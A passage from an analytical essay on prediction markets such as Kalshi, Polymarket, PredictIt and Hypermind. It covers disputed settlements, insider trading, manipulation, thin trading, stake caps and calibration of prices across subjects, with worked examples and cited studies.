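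Kalshi then made matters worse by clarifying that it would use the last price before "confirmed reports" of the death. Nobody had confirmed it yet, so traders could still push up the price at which they would be paid. A second clarification moved the cut-off back to the death itself. Kalshi paused trading in the afternoon and completed the settlement about 19 hours later, according to *Kalshi’s Botched Khamenei Market Could Be A Problem* (O'Boyle, 2026).

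In the end Kalshi settled the market at the last price before the first strike, at 1:14 a.m. Eastern time, which was just under 2 cents. People who had held positions before the strike received that price. Those who had bought afterwards at higher prices got the difference back, and Kalshi refunded everyone's fees. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, promised that "not a single user will lose a dollar", but anyone who had paid 5 cents for Yes a week earlier and still held it lost about 3 cents per contract.

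Polymarket's international exchange settled a similar contract as Yes. A thousand Yes contracts bought at 2 cents each, or $20 in total, would have returned $1,000 there and about $20 on Kalshi. On 2 March, Kalshi filed an amendment to put the death rule in its general rulebook. Traders sued Kalshi on 5 March, alleging that it had used the death clause to avoid paying what it owed, according to Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets*. Mansour replied that the rules had been clear. The published terms support him on the refusal to pay Yes in full, but they don't excuse the incomplete title, the promotion on the day or the first clarification.

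### Inside information

Some people already know the answers to questions about war and government, a problem that clear wording can't fix. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant, Gannon Van Dyke, with using classified information about the operation to capture Maduro to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) calls this the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. In another suspicious case, from a Bloomberg report quoted by Next Event Horizon, six Polymarket accounts created in February made about $1 million by betting that the US would strike Iran by the 28th. Some of their purchases came hours before the first explosions. The bets don't prove inside knowledge, since ship and aircraft movements had already suggested that an attack might be coming.

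Trades on inside information usually make prices more accurate. If an official who knows about a planned strike buys Yes at 10 cents, the price rises and warns the public. It also warns the target, which is one reason governments want to stop such trades.

Ordinary traders and market makers pay for the insider's profit. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and one trader in ten knows the outcome. The rest know nothing and buy or sell Yes equally often. Picture 1,000 such contracts, with one trader arriving at each:

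- In the 100 contracts that will end in Yes, 10 insiders and 45 others buy Yes.
- In the 900 that will end in No, 405 uninformed traders buy Yes, while the insiders sell.

A market maker therefore sells Yes 460 times and has to pay out on 55 of those sales, so she must charge 12 cents to break even. By the same reasoning, she can pay at most 8.3 cents when she buys Yes. If half the traders were insiders, she would have to sell at 25 cents and buy at 3.6 cents. Observers would then learn more from each trade, but uninformed traders would pay 25 cents for a contract worth 10 cents on average, and many would stop trading.

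It is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from insiders. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) describes a study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, in which Gómez-Cram and colleagues attributed most of the movement of prices towards the truth to 3.14% of accounts, or about 54,000. They flagged only 1,950 accounts as possible insiders. Skilled research using public information may therefore contribute more to accuracy than inside information does, though a few insiders could still dominate a particular contract. The risk is greatest for contracts on whether something will happen by a given date, which account for 87.5% of documented insider cases.

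In early March 2026, Polymarket's international rulebook still didn't ban trading on inside information. The company tightened the rules for both its exchanges on 19 March, according to *Polymarket Enhances Integrity Regulations for Prediction Markets* (Miller, 2026). The new rules will be hard to enforce on the international exchange, which O'Boyle notes doesn't check its customers' identities.

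### Mention markets and manipulation

A mention market is a contract on whether someone will say a particular word, for example in a speech or interview. A speechwriter who has read the draft and buys Yes is trading on inside information. The speaker can manipulate the outcome by buying Yes and then adding the word.

PTG (2026), a trade association of professional trading firms, urged the CFTC in July to keep mention markets off US exchanges. It argued that one person controls the result, that disputes arise over audio quality and partial words, and that the prices contain no useful information. It also warned that market makers who expect to lose to insiders will widen their spreads, offer less or leave.

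The first two objections are strong. Users disputed about 1% of Polymarket's contracts on what Donald Trump and other political and media figures would say, more than three times the overall rate. The claim that prices are useless is weaker, because a speaker's past speeches and the day's news give outsiders some evidence of what the speaker will say. Part of PTG's legal argument is also weak, because it relies on a factor in the CFTC's June proposal that concerns single actions in a game, and a press conference is not a game. The Commodity Exchange Act's general ban on easily manipulated contracts seems a better basis for PTG's case.

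Politicians can also influence contracts on their own careers. Kalshi banned a Virginia candidate for trading on markets about his own campaign, and he sued the company, according to Law360's *'FBoy Island' Star-Turned-Va. Candidate Sues Over Kalshi Fine*.

Other manipulators try to change the price without changing the event. A campaign donor might buy Yes to make a weak candidate look popular. If he pushes the price from 30 to 40 cents when the true chance is 30%, he pays an average of about 35 cents for contracts worth 30, and anyone who notices can profit by selling to him. The false price lasts longer if few people are trading against him. An insider, by contrast, makes money from trades that move the price towards the truth.

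An objective source doesn't rule out manipulation either. Mahrous cites research that found traders manipulating the settlement of Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts, but not its fifteen-minute ones. A trader who pushes the price of bitcoin at the moment of settlement can profit even though the contract settles exactly by its terms.

### Narrower questions

A contentious question can cost a platform more than it earns in fees. Kalshi would have made around $500,000 in fees on the Khamenei contract, but refunds left it with a $2.2 million loss. PTG notes that the CFTC's June proposal could also have forced an exchange to cancel a contract after weeks of trading and return what buyers had paid, erasing any gains.

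Public anger can also end a market. Polymarket removed its contracts on a nuclear detonation in March 2026, during the war with Iran. In October it withdrew a contract on a sexual-assault case at Cornell University after more than $450,000 of trading, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Pulls Cornell Case Contract After Public Objections* (2026).

A platform that wants to keep covering a subject can ask about something easier to measure. It might offer a contract on next quarter's growth figure instead of "Will there be a recession?", or on the price of oil instead of "Will there be a war in the Gulf?" Precise questions also seem to attract more trading. In Mahrous's data, 83% of the contracts with the most specific wording reached $1,000 in volume, compared with 50.5% of the least specific, though other differences between the contracts may explain part of the gap.

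But a substitute can be easy to settle without tracking the original event. Oil prices may rise because of a hurricane, or stay low during a short war. Kalshi's contract on Khamenei had the same weakness. Mansour defended it by pointing out that a change of leader in Iran affects security and oil prices worldwide. As O'Boyle replied, those effects are probably largest when a leader is killed, the one kind of exit the contract didn't cover.

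## What thin trading does to prices

A clearly worded question can still have an inaccurate price if few people trade it, because the profit from correcting the error may not cover the cost of the research.

### What a 10-point error is worth

Suppose Yes costs 50 cents, the true chance is 60%, and makers are offering 2,000 contracts at that price, each paying $1 if the outcome is Yes. A trader who buys them all pays $1,000 and collects $1,200 on average, so her expected profit from the pricing error is $200. Kalshi's taker fee cuts that to $165, and she has a 40% chance of losing everything she paid.

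She also has to pay for her research. It is worth doing only if

cost of research < contracts on offer × (error − fee per contract).

If a trader spends $500 on research and 2,000 contracts are on offer at 50 cents, the price must be wrong by about 27 points for her to break even. With 200,000 contracts on offer, an error of just over 2 points is enough. She also can't know in advance which prices are wrong, so if she finds an error in one question out of four, her profit on that one has to cover the research on all four.

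The reward for correcting a price can also depend on the direction of the error. In the order book for April 2025 inflation, someone who knew the true chance was 42% could have made about $920, before fees, by buying the Yes contracts offered at 32 and 33 cents. Someone who knew it was 18% could have traded at most 60 contracts at the best price on the other side, for a gain of $6.

Most contracts on Kalshi are small enough for thin trading to matter. Even after excluding the smallest contracts, Bürgi and colleagues found that the two sides together staked $8,982 on the median contract over its whole life, and an average of $1,199 on contracts in the least-traded tenth. If prices in the median contract had always been 10 points wrong, a trader who took the right side of every trade would have made about $900.

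A thin market can still have a good price if traders can copy it from a busier one. Copying takes little effort, but traders can still face obstacles. *The Extent of Price Misalignment* describes what stopped them from closing price gaps between Intrade and the larger exchange Betfair. They had to put up enough cash to cover the worst possible loss on both exchanges, they risked losing money on currency movements, and some feared that one of the exchanges would close while holding their money.

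### Old prices and wide gaps

*Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) defines a stale price as one that stays the same despite public news that should plausibly have changed it. Suppose a contract last traded at 40 cents on Monday. On Wednesday a court ruling makes the event much more likely, and market makers replace their old offers with new ones to buy at 55 cents and sell at 75. Until somebody trades, a website that displays the last trade will still show 40%.

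The midpoint of the new offers, 65 cents, is a better guess, but the gap between the buy and sell offers could stay open for days while well-informed people's estimates differ from the midpoint by up to 10 points.

Stale prices are easiest to spot when a question has several possible answers, because the chances should add up to 100%. Sethi (2016), in *Fee Structure Distortions in Prediction Markets*, found that PredictIt's last-trade prices on which party would win the presidency added up to 108%. Old trades explained only part of the excess, because traders could buy No on all three listed outcomes for $1.96, and two of those bets were certain to pay a total of $2.

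PredictIt's fee on profits could turn the gain from that trade into a loss. Suppose the three No contracts cost 30, 70 and 96 cents, and the exchange takes a tenth of the profit on each winner without deducting the loss on the loser. If the 70-cent contract loses, the two winners make a profit of 74 cents, on which the fee is 7.4 cents. That turns a 4-cent gain into a 3.4-cent loss, so nobody has a reason to correct the prices.

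Thin markets should also be easier to manipulate, according to the model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025). Later traders partly reverse a manipulator's effect on the price, quickly at first and then more slowly as the price nears its old level. Some of the effect can last because people treat the price as evidence.

### The traders who set the price

In 1992, Robert Forsythe and three colleagues suggested that a market's price can be right even if most of its traders are badly biased, because a small group of active, unbiased traders sets it. They proposed this marginal-trader hypothesis to explain the Iowa exchange's success in forecasting the 1988 election, when only members of the University of Iowa could trade.

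Crane and Strumpf use a simple model in which each person trades in proportion to the gap between her belief and the price. For example, 900 fans might think their candidate has a 70% chance, and each buy one contract for every point the price is below 70. Ten professionals might put the chance at 55%, and each sell 810 contracts for every point the price is above 55. Buying would equal selling at 56.5 cents, where the fans want 12,150 contracts (900 × 13.5) and the professionals sell the same number (10 × 810 × 1.5). The fans outnumber the professionals by 90 to 1 but move the price only 1.5 points above the professionals' estimate. The professionals' trading makes the price more accurate only if they are right.

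Crane and Strumpf tested whether a real market works like this, using anonymised records that Kalshi supplied of its election trading from 4 October to 5 November 2024. They didn't know how anyone voted, so they used the vote in each trader's home zip code. A trader from an area that voted 80% for Trump counted as 0.8 Republican and 0.2 Democrat. They then compared the share of money each group put on Republican wins. The last column of the table gives the difference in percentage points.

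| Trades per account | Share of accounts | Share of volume | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 6.8 |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 6.9 |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 4.5 |
| More than 100 | 5.3% | 93.3% | −0.2 |

Accounts with more than 100 trades did 93% of the trading, and the direction of their positions was unrelated to local politics. The 0.2% of accounts with more than 5,000 trades did 79% of the trading.

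Many heavy traders are market makers, who hold Yes and No at the same time, so their positions reflect which of their offers other people accepted rather than what they believe. Crane and Strumpf split the heavy traders into two groups to check whether this explained their smaller partisan gap, and found that it partly did. Two-sided traders supplied about four-fifths of the heavy traders' volume and had no significant partisan gap. Heavy traders who mostly bought one side had a gap of 4.8 points. In a comparison limited to areas where one party won more than 75% of the vote, their gap was about 20 points, against 31 to 37 for people with ten trades or fewer.

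Heavy traders who bet on one side still lean towards the candidate their neighbours favour, though less than casual traders do. Crane and Strumpf call their results the first direct confirmation of the marginal-trader hypothesis in a major election market. That claim seems a little strong. They have good evidence that most of the money on Kalshi was politically neutral, but neutral traders can be wrong, and they concede that Kalshi's price may have followed prices on other exchanges.

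### Twenty-four House districts

The hypothesis also requires the professionals to trade. On 31 October 2024, less than a week before the election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts. They attracted $236,000 in total, compared with $10.1 million for Kalshi's Senate contracts and $47.5 million for its state-level presidential contracts.

Over those six days, Kalshi's prices had a Brier score of 0.241, barely better than the 0.25 of a coin flip. The district forecasts of FiveThirtyEight, a poll-based election model, scored 0.192, and Kalshi had the better score in only four of the 24 districts. Polymarket did about as badly as Kalshi in the 16 districts they both listed, scoring 0.229 against Kalshi's 0.223. A single contract on which party would control the House attracted $424,000 and also did worse than FiveThirtyEight, scoring 0.264 against 0.233.

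Crane and Strumpf calculated that a trader who bought one Kalshi contract per district per day, on whichever side FiveThirtyEight favoured, would have made 58 cents for every dollar staked. The purchases would have been tiny, perhaps $70 in all, and the calculation ignores fees and doesn't show how much more she could have bought before the prices moved. But FiveThirtyEight's forecasts were public, so traders didn't need expensive research. They either didn't notice the difference between the forecasts and the prices, didn't trust the model, or didn't think the profit was worth the trouble.

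Six days of data are limited evidence. If the two forecasters were equally good and the districts were independent, Kalshi would do this badly about once in 1,300 tries. But a national swing affects every district, so they were not independent, and the contracts were new as well as thin. Crane and Strumpf accept that they can't tell a thin-market effect from a bad week. They note that Kalshi did comparably well in the Senate races, which had about forty times as much money. Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025), in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, similarly found that no model beat the market on the headline contract, but some clearly beat it in less visible races. This supports a thin-market effect, though it comes from the same election.

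The House contracts averaged about $9,800 each, slightly more than the median contract in Bürgi and colleagues' data, so they were not unusually small for Kalshi. They were unusual in having a good public forecast to compare them with.

### What a cap on stakes does

A cap on stakes can make a busy market behave like a thin one. Under PredictIt's old limit of $850 per contract, a trader who found a 50-cent contract worth 60 cents could buy 1,700 of them and expect to make $170 before fees, even if many more were on offer. No single wrong price on PredictIt could therefore make anyone rich, which weakens the common challenge, discussed in *Limits of Current US Prediction Markets (PredictIt Case Study)*, that people who know better than a market should be rich.

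A cap also gives the crowd's biases more influence. If each of the ten professionals in the earlier example could hold at most 135 contracts, the price would rise from 56.5 to 68.5 cents. Together they would reach their limit after selling 1,350 contracts, which is exactly how many the 900 fans want to buy at 68.5 cents. The economist David Rothschild made this point about PredictIt in *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022). He thought the price in some of its markets looked closer to the average trader's view than to the marginal trader's, because a very confident person could not "swoop in" and correct it.

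PredictIt's traders did bet along party lines. In Crane and Strumpf's data from its 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats placed 36%. That 22-point gap is much bigger than any in the Kalshi table, but the Kalshi figures use neighbours' votes, a less precise measure of a trader's politics than her own registration. The PredictIt gap is also based on only 61 Republicans and 178 Democrats. People who had donated to Hillary Clinton's campaign bought more Trump shares than otherwise similar traders, which Crane and Strumpf interpret as insurance against a result the donors feared.

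In the last month of the 2024 campaign, PredictIt priced Trump's chance of winning at 53% on average, while Kalshi, Polymarket, Betfair and the British bookmakers averaged 57% to 60%. PredictIt's Brier score was 0.219, worse than the others' 0.166 to 0.185. The scores are weak evidence, because PredictIt would have had the best of the five if Trump had lost. The price gap is better evidence, because it persisted even though anyone could see the other exchanges' prices. A trader limited to $850 who bought at 53 cents, believing from the other exchanges' prices that Trump's chance was 5 points higher, could have expected to make only about $80 before fees. *Limits to Arbitrage and Prediction Market Efficiency*, a working paper by Zitzewitz (2026), studies the cap's effect on prices directly, and Crane and Strumpf cite it in support of this explanation.

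But the cap can't fully explain PredictIt's pricing errors. Iowa's limit was tighter, at $500, yet Stershic and Gujral, in *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets*, found PredictIt's contracts chronically mispriced compared with Iowa's. The other main difference was PredictIt's fee on profits. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) also points out that much of the evidence for prediction markets' accuracy comes from exchanges with strict limits, including these two. A cap seems to make errors more likely to last without making prices useless.

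### When more trading doesn't help

A market is liquid if people can cheaply trade large amounts in it. Tetlock (2008), in *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, found that prices were no more accurate in liquid markets than in thinly traded ones, although they should be if thin trading harms prices. He recorded prices and offers on the exchange TradeSports about every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006. His contracts all settled within a day and covered sports, such as whether the Yankees would win a game, and finance, such as whether the Dow Jones index would close at least 50 points up.

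Tetlock measured liquidity by the gap between the best buy and sell offers, the number of contracts on offer and the amount already traded. Sports and financial contracts both had a small favourite–longshot bias, which was about as large in liquid contracts as in illiquid ones. The abstract of a related study, *Does Liquidity Affect Securities Market Efficiency?*, reports significant mispricing in the most liquid markets but none in the less liquid ones.

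Prices in liquid markets also tended to stay closer to 50%, especially in finance. In Tetlock's illustration, a financial contract with a 2-point gap between buy and sell offers might cost 75 cents, while a similar one with a 4-point gap would cost 83 cents. He treats the 83-cent price as more informative, which is reasonable only if both prices are about equally well calibrated.

Tetlock's explanation is that some makers are slow to react. Suppose makers are offering Yes contracts on a baseball team at 60 cents, and a home run raises the team's chance of winning to 66%. If only 50 contracts are on offer, alert traders buy them at once and the price rises, but if 5,000 are on offer, the price stays at 60 cents until traders have bought them all. Tetlock's trading records fit this explanation. During busy spells within an event, takers made just over 1 cent per dollar of face value at the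 makers' expense. Before events began, when there was less news, makers made about 1 cent from takers.

In more recent election markets, prices may instead overreact to news and then swing back. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* quotes a study suggesting that attention, liquidity and speculative trading can cause this.

Tetlock's results don't contradict the House case as much as they seem to, because he left out the thinnest markets. He dropped observations where people had traded fewer than ten contracts, where fewer than ten were on offer, or where the gap between offers was above 10 points. Traders could also price his financial contracts without original research, since they could watch the Dow itself and some ran programs that kept TradeSports prices in line with the big exchanges. A plausible reading of both studies is that a market needs enough trading to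 attract a few well-informed people, and that trading beyond that point may add little.

### Small prizes at Hypermind

Hypermind, the play-money market, reports that its prices are about as accurate as those of the large exchanges. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) covers 1,141 markets from May 2014 to July 2026, mostly on elections, geopolitics and economics. The best traders shared €72,000 in prizes over those twelve years, or about €63 per market. Hypermind published the report itself and has an interest in the result.

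Hypermind's prices had a Brier score of 0.119 at the midpoint of each market's life, compared with 0.165 for Polymarket and 0.199 for Kalshi. Part of the difference arose because Polymarket and Kalshi had more sports questions and scored worst on them. After Servan-Schreiber reweighted their results to match Hypermind's mix of subjects, Polymarket scored 0.155 and Kalshi 0.151.

However, these scores come from different questions. The comparison uses 259 Polymarket markets and 183 Kalshi markets that Brier.fyi, an independent project, selected because other platforms had similar questions. Brier.fyi did not match them with Hypermind's questions. Some of the groups are also very small. For example, only about 13 of the Kalshi markets were on the economy, but they make up 21% of Kalshi's reweighted score.

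Hypermind's figure also includes questions with three or more possible answers, and the report scores each answer separately, which makes a low score easier to get. Someone who knows nothing about a five-candidate race and gives each candidate 20% will score 0.16, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% on a yes-or-no question. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Hypermind's questions with only two possible answers scored about 0.125 on the same scale, averaged over the whole time they were open.

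Other differences may have worked against Hypermind. Many of its questions stayed open for months or years, so their midpoints were long before the answer was known. The questions also don't appear to have been especially easy. Of the yes-or-no questions, 62% ended in No, and a forecaster who was always certain of No would have done much worse than one who always said 50%.

The report also compares calibration across far more markets and finds average errors of 1.6 to 2 points on all three platforms. But 88% of the Kalshi markets in that comparison were priced between 45% and 50%, so Kalshi's figure mostly reflects its short-term, nearly even bets.

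Servan-Schreiber himself calls the comparison of Brier scores only suggestive and says a conclusive one would need prices taken at the same moments on identically worded questions. His more modest conclusion that Hypermind is in the same range as the other two seems fair.

This is better evidence about small stakes than about thin trading, because Hypermind averaged about 860 trades per market, whereas half of Kalshi's questions had 47 or fewer. Hypermind also gives good traders more influence without paying them much. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money and nobody gets a refill, so bad traders run out while good ones can make larger trades. A small exchange may not need large stakes if it has enough people who care about the questions.

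### Does sport help the other subjects?

Supporters of sports-heavy exchanges can argue that someone who opens an account to bet on basketball may later buy a contract on inflation. A trading firm that has already connected its software to Kalshi for football can also quote prices on interest-rate contracts at little extra cost, and the exchange can use its sports fees to reward market makers in quieter markets.

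Sport could also draw traders away from other markets. People have limited money and attention, trading firms will send their best staff to the busiest markets, and an exchange can put only so many contracts on its front page. Sport attracts many casual bettors, and better-informed traders profit from their losses. But when a bettor loses $100 on a football game, the money goes to whoever took the other side of that bet. Someone who researched vaccine uptake can profit from that bettor only if the bettor also trades on vaccines.

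The most direct evidence, from Tetlock's study, suggests that sport draws traders away from financial contracts, at least for a few hours. When sports trading picked up on TradeSports, liquidity in its financial contracts fell. He suggests that games distracted some of the financial traders. Prices in the financial contracts still moved closer to the eventual outcomes, which fits his finding that greater liquidity didn't make prices more accurate. The study doesn't show whether sport brings in more financial traders over several years.

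Kalshi's recent history offers some evidence that sports markets help trading elsewhere and some that they hurt it. Its trading outside sport grew roughly thirteenfold in the year to May 2026, but over about the same period it gained publicity, new institutional customers and a friendlier regulator, which could also explain the growth. In Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?*, the median volume of potentially useful markets fell by about half, but the platforms also listed many more questions, which could lower the median even if no existing market lost traders. Bürgi and colleagues got similar results on prices using only data up to December 2024, before Kalshi offered sport, but their full data end too soon after that to show much of an effect.

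A better test would follow contracts that Kalshi offered in nearly the same form before and after it added sports, such as those on monthly inflation and daily temperatures. Researchers could compare the year before January 2025 with the year after March 2025, when sports trading took off. For each contract, they would record the gap between the best offers to buy and sell, the money available within 3 cents of the midpoint, and the Brier score at a fixed time before settlement. They would need saved copies of the order book, because a list of trades doesn't include offers that nobody accepted.

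They would also need to compare Kalshi with an exchange that offers little sport, perhaps ForecastEx. Suppose the money on offer in a typical inflation contract rose from $2,000 to $5,000 on Kalshi and from $2,000 to $3,000 on ForecastEx. Sport might then explain $2,000 of Kalshi's $3,000 increase, if nothing else had affected the two exchanges differently. Accuracy would be harder to test, since there are only about twelve inflation reports a year. Temperature contracts settle every day in several cities and would give a much larger sample.

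Kalshi's legal troubles could provide a second test if it has to withdraw sports contracts in some states but not others. Its account records would show whether people in the states that lose those contracts then trade more or less on inflation and the weather. Less trading would suggest that sports had been bringing them in, and more would suggest that sports had been distracting them. This test would be of little use for studying market makers, because they serve customers in every state from the same order book. Researchers could instead check whether market makers' offers on other subjects shrink during the football season and recover when it ends.

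Even if sport brings in traders, they can only trade what an exchange lists. *Mantic Monday* raises the possibility that Polymarket and Kalshi don't list the questions that important disagreements depend on.

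## Accuracy compared across subjects

By raw Brier score, Polymarket's prices are about ten times as accurate on US elections as on professional basketball. *Polymarket Calibration Analysis Across 4 Domains*, a student project from the Laidlaw Scholars Network, gives scores (lower is better) of about 0.02 for elections, 0.080 for economic releases, 0.130 for film awards, and 0.199 for National Basketball Association (NBA) games an hour before they start. The ranking mostly reflects how predictable the events were, since the basketball prices were almost perfectly calibrated while the election prices were too close to 50%.

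### Close games and crowded fields

A forecaster who knew the true probability q of every event would still have an expected Brier score of q × (1 − q), because she couldn't know how each event would turn out. If the favourite has a 60% chance in every game, her expected score is 0.24. Someone who knows nothing about the teams and always says 50% scores 0.25, so knowing the true probabilities improves the score by only 0.01.

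Suppose an exchange lists a separate contract on each of 30 candidates for a party's nomination, one of whom will win. Someone who has never heard of any of them can give each a chance of 1 in 30. Her score is (1/30) × (29/30), or 0.032. She looks seven times better than the perfect forecaster of games because 29 of the 30 contracts end in No, and she gave every contract a low probability.

The table also includes a forecaster who knows the candidates' true chances, which are 60% for the favourite, 20% for the runner-up, and 20% shared equally by the other 28. In the last row, the exchange also lists 30 people with no chance.

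| Questions | Forecaster | Brier score | Baseline's score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games with a 60% favourite | Knows the true chances | 0.240 | 0.250 | 0.04 |
| 30 candidates | Knows nothing | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0 |
| 30 candidates | Knows the true chances | 0.020 | 0.032 | 0.38 |
| The same race with 60 names | Knows the true chances | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.39 |

Adding 30 names with no real chance halves the raw score but barely changes the skill score. Skill scores are therefore better for comparing subjects, but a low one in sport may only mean that the games are close, since nobody can get a skill score above 0.04 on the games in the first row. Researchers need another forecast of the same events, such as a poll or a professional survey, to find out whether traders did well.

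Mixing different kinds of question can also inflate a skill score. Suppose half the contracts in a category cover evenly matched two-way races and half cover candidates in 30-person fields. A forecaster who gives each contract in the first half a 50% chance and each in the second a 1 in 30 chance has a skill score of 0.28 against the category's overall base rate, without knowing anything about any candidate. Political categories often contain such a mix.

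### Useful prices can be badly calibrated

Statisticians split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between a price and how often events at that price happen. Resolution measures how far those frequencies spread around the overall base rate, so higher resolution is better. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always predicts the base rate.

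A hypothetical market prices half its events at 30 cents and half at 70 cents, but the first group happens 10% of the time and the second 90%. Every price is 20 points off, so the calibration error is 0.04. The resolution is 0.16, the uncertainty is 0.25, and the Brier score is 0.13. A second market prices half its events at 40 cents and half at 60 cents, and these events happen exactly 40% and 60% of the time. It has no calibration error, but its resolution is only 0.01 and its Brier score is 0.24.

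The first market has a skill score of 0.48 and the second has 0.04. Almost anyone making a decision would prefer the first market's prices. Someone who knew about the second market's lean could correct for it and raise that market's score to 0.09.

### Six subjects on Kalshi

Political prices on Kalshi are a real example of this combination. Le studied 353 million trades on 429,000 contracts, including 64.7 million trades on Kalshi and the rest on Polymarket. The calibration estimates use only 58.7 million trades from Kalshi and 135.6 million from Polymarket, mainly because Le leaves out the most extreme prices. The study compares six subjects on Kalshi but three on Polymarket, where finance, weather and entertainment had too little trading.

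The table gives Le's results for Kalshi, with each trade weighted by its number of contracts. The skill scores are calculated from the parts of the Brier score that Le reports. The calibration gap is the average distance between price and outcome frequency across ten price bands. For the last column, Le fitted a curve, assuming only that a higher price never means a lower chance.

| Subject | Brier score | Skill | Calibration gap | Chance of Yes at 75 cents |
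|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.119 | 0.51 | 11.7 points | 89% |
| Finance and economics | 0.156 | 0.35 | 1.6 points | 77% |
| Entertainment | 0.160 | 0.35 | 2.2 points | 74% |
| Weather | 0.172 | 0.25 | 1.6 points | 69% |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.174 | 0.30 | 0.7 points | 75% |
| Sport | 0.185 | 0.25 | 0.8 points | 78% |

Politics has the best Brier score, the highest skill and by far the worst calibration. Perfect calibration would lower the Brier score of political prices from 0.119 to 0.095 and raise their skill to about 0.61.

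A Princeton undergraduate thesis, *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), found much the same difference in skill between subjects on Polymarket as on Kalshi, despite sampling prices differently. It covers 188,509 settled markets and almost 1.9 million daily prices from November 2022 to December 2025. Skill was 0.398 overall, lowest in sport at 0.264 and highest in politics at 0.565. An exchange's overall skill score must therefore depend heavily on its mix of subjects. Servan-Schreiber reports a higher score for Hypermind, 0.456, but Hypermind's questions are mostly about elections, geopolitics and economics.

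The higher accuracy of political markets doesn't show that political traders are more skilled than sports traders, because many elections have an obvious winner, while sports leagues try to keep their games close. In the Laidlaw data, the contract with the highest price won in 94% to 99% of elections but only 66% to 68% of NBA games. Five days of news before a game improved the basketball Brier score only from 0.216 to 0.199.

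### How the lean changes with time

In Le's analysis, a recalibration slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The table gives Kalshi's slopes by the time left before a contract closes.

| Subject | Under 1 hour | 12–24 hours | 24–48 hours | 2 days–1 week | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
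| Sport | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance and economics | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Based on the slope alone, a 70-cent political contract that closes in two days to a month has about an 83% chance of paying out. For a 70-cent sports contract, the chance is about 71% a day or two before closing and 81% when closing is more than a month away. Accurate prices on tonight's game are therefore little evidence that prices on next season's champion are accurate. A 70-cent weather contract in its last hour has only about a 64% chance of paying out.

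These conversions ignore the intercept, the general tilt towards Yes or No. In politics the intercepts average close to zero. In cryptocurrency their typical size is 0.41, enough for a 50-cent price to correspond to a 40% or 60% chance, so the slopes alone don't fully describe how accurate those prices are.

Polymarket's political prices also lean towards 50%. Excluding the last three hours, when Polymarket's time stamps are too imprecise, its average slope was 1.45 in politics and 1.06 in both sport and cryptocurrency. On Kalshi the averages were 1.61 in politics, 1.15 in sport and 1.12 in cryptocurrency. But more than a month before closing, Polymarket's political slope was only 1.08, compared with 1.73 on Kalshi. Political prices seem to have been too close to 50% on both exchanges in the last weeks before closing, but the lean more than a month out may be particular to Kalshi.

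### How much of the pattern is noise

Le's most detailed breakdown of the Kalshi data estimates a slope for each of the 216 combinations of six subjects, nine time ranges and four trade sizes. A formula based on these three characteristics accounts for 87% of the variation among the slopes. That percentage is inflated because the formula has 72 adjustable numbers. When Le shuffled the slopes at random, the same formula still accounted for a third of the variation on average.

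A bigger problem is that thousands of trades can depend on one outcome. Allowing for this made the margins of error roughly 50 times larger than if every trade were independent. Le then estimated that 46% of the variation among the slopes reflects real differences, with a plausible range of 31% to 62%, and that the rest is noise.

The bias in politics remains after this correction. Weather and entertainment also have slopes clearly below the average, while the slopes for sport, cryptocurrency, and finance and economics can't be distinguished from it. Individual entries in the table are less reliable. For example, the 0.82 for finance between 24 and 48 hours could easily be due to chance.

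Even the corrected margins may be too narrow for politics. Suppose an exchange prices one candidate at 60 cents in each of seven close states. If he wins all seven, as Donald Trump did with the swing states in 2024, the prices look far too low, and if he loses all seven, they look far too high. Le's correction groups contracts that belong to the same event, but it doesn't link separate races that the same national swing decided.

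The Polymarket result is also less independent than it looks, because both exchanges had bets on many of the same elections. Le also found slopes above 1 at every time range in other races, those for governor and for mayor of New York, but the slopes range from 1.12 to 4.02, which suggests small samples. The 2026 midterms took place after the data end and offer a new test.

### A good weather forecast with overconfident prices

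*Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) provides the kind of rival forecast that skill scores lack. Kalshi lists contracts on the next day's high temperature in each city, typically one for every two-degree range, and together their prices imply a forecast. Crosier compared five years of these forecasts for seven American cities with the leading public ones. The market was more accurate than the best of them, the US government's National Blend of Models, in six of the seven cities. After the first hour of trading, the market's typical error across all the cities was about 10% smaller than the government's. The government forecast also moved four times as far towards the market between updates as the market moved towards it.

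Le's finding that short-range weather prices are too extreme is consistent with this, because Crosier measures the error in the market's central estimate of the temperature, while Le tests the probabilities around it. If traders correctly expect a high of about 84°F but price the 84–85°F contract at 70 cents when contracts like it pay out only half the time, they are overconfident, but their central estimate could still beat every public forecast.

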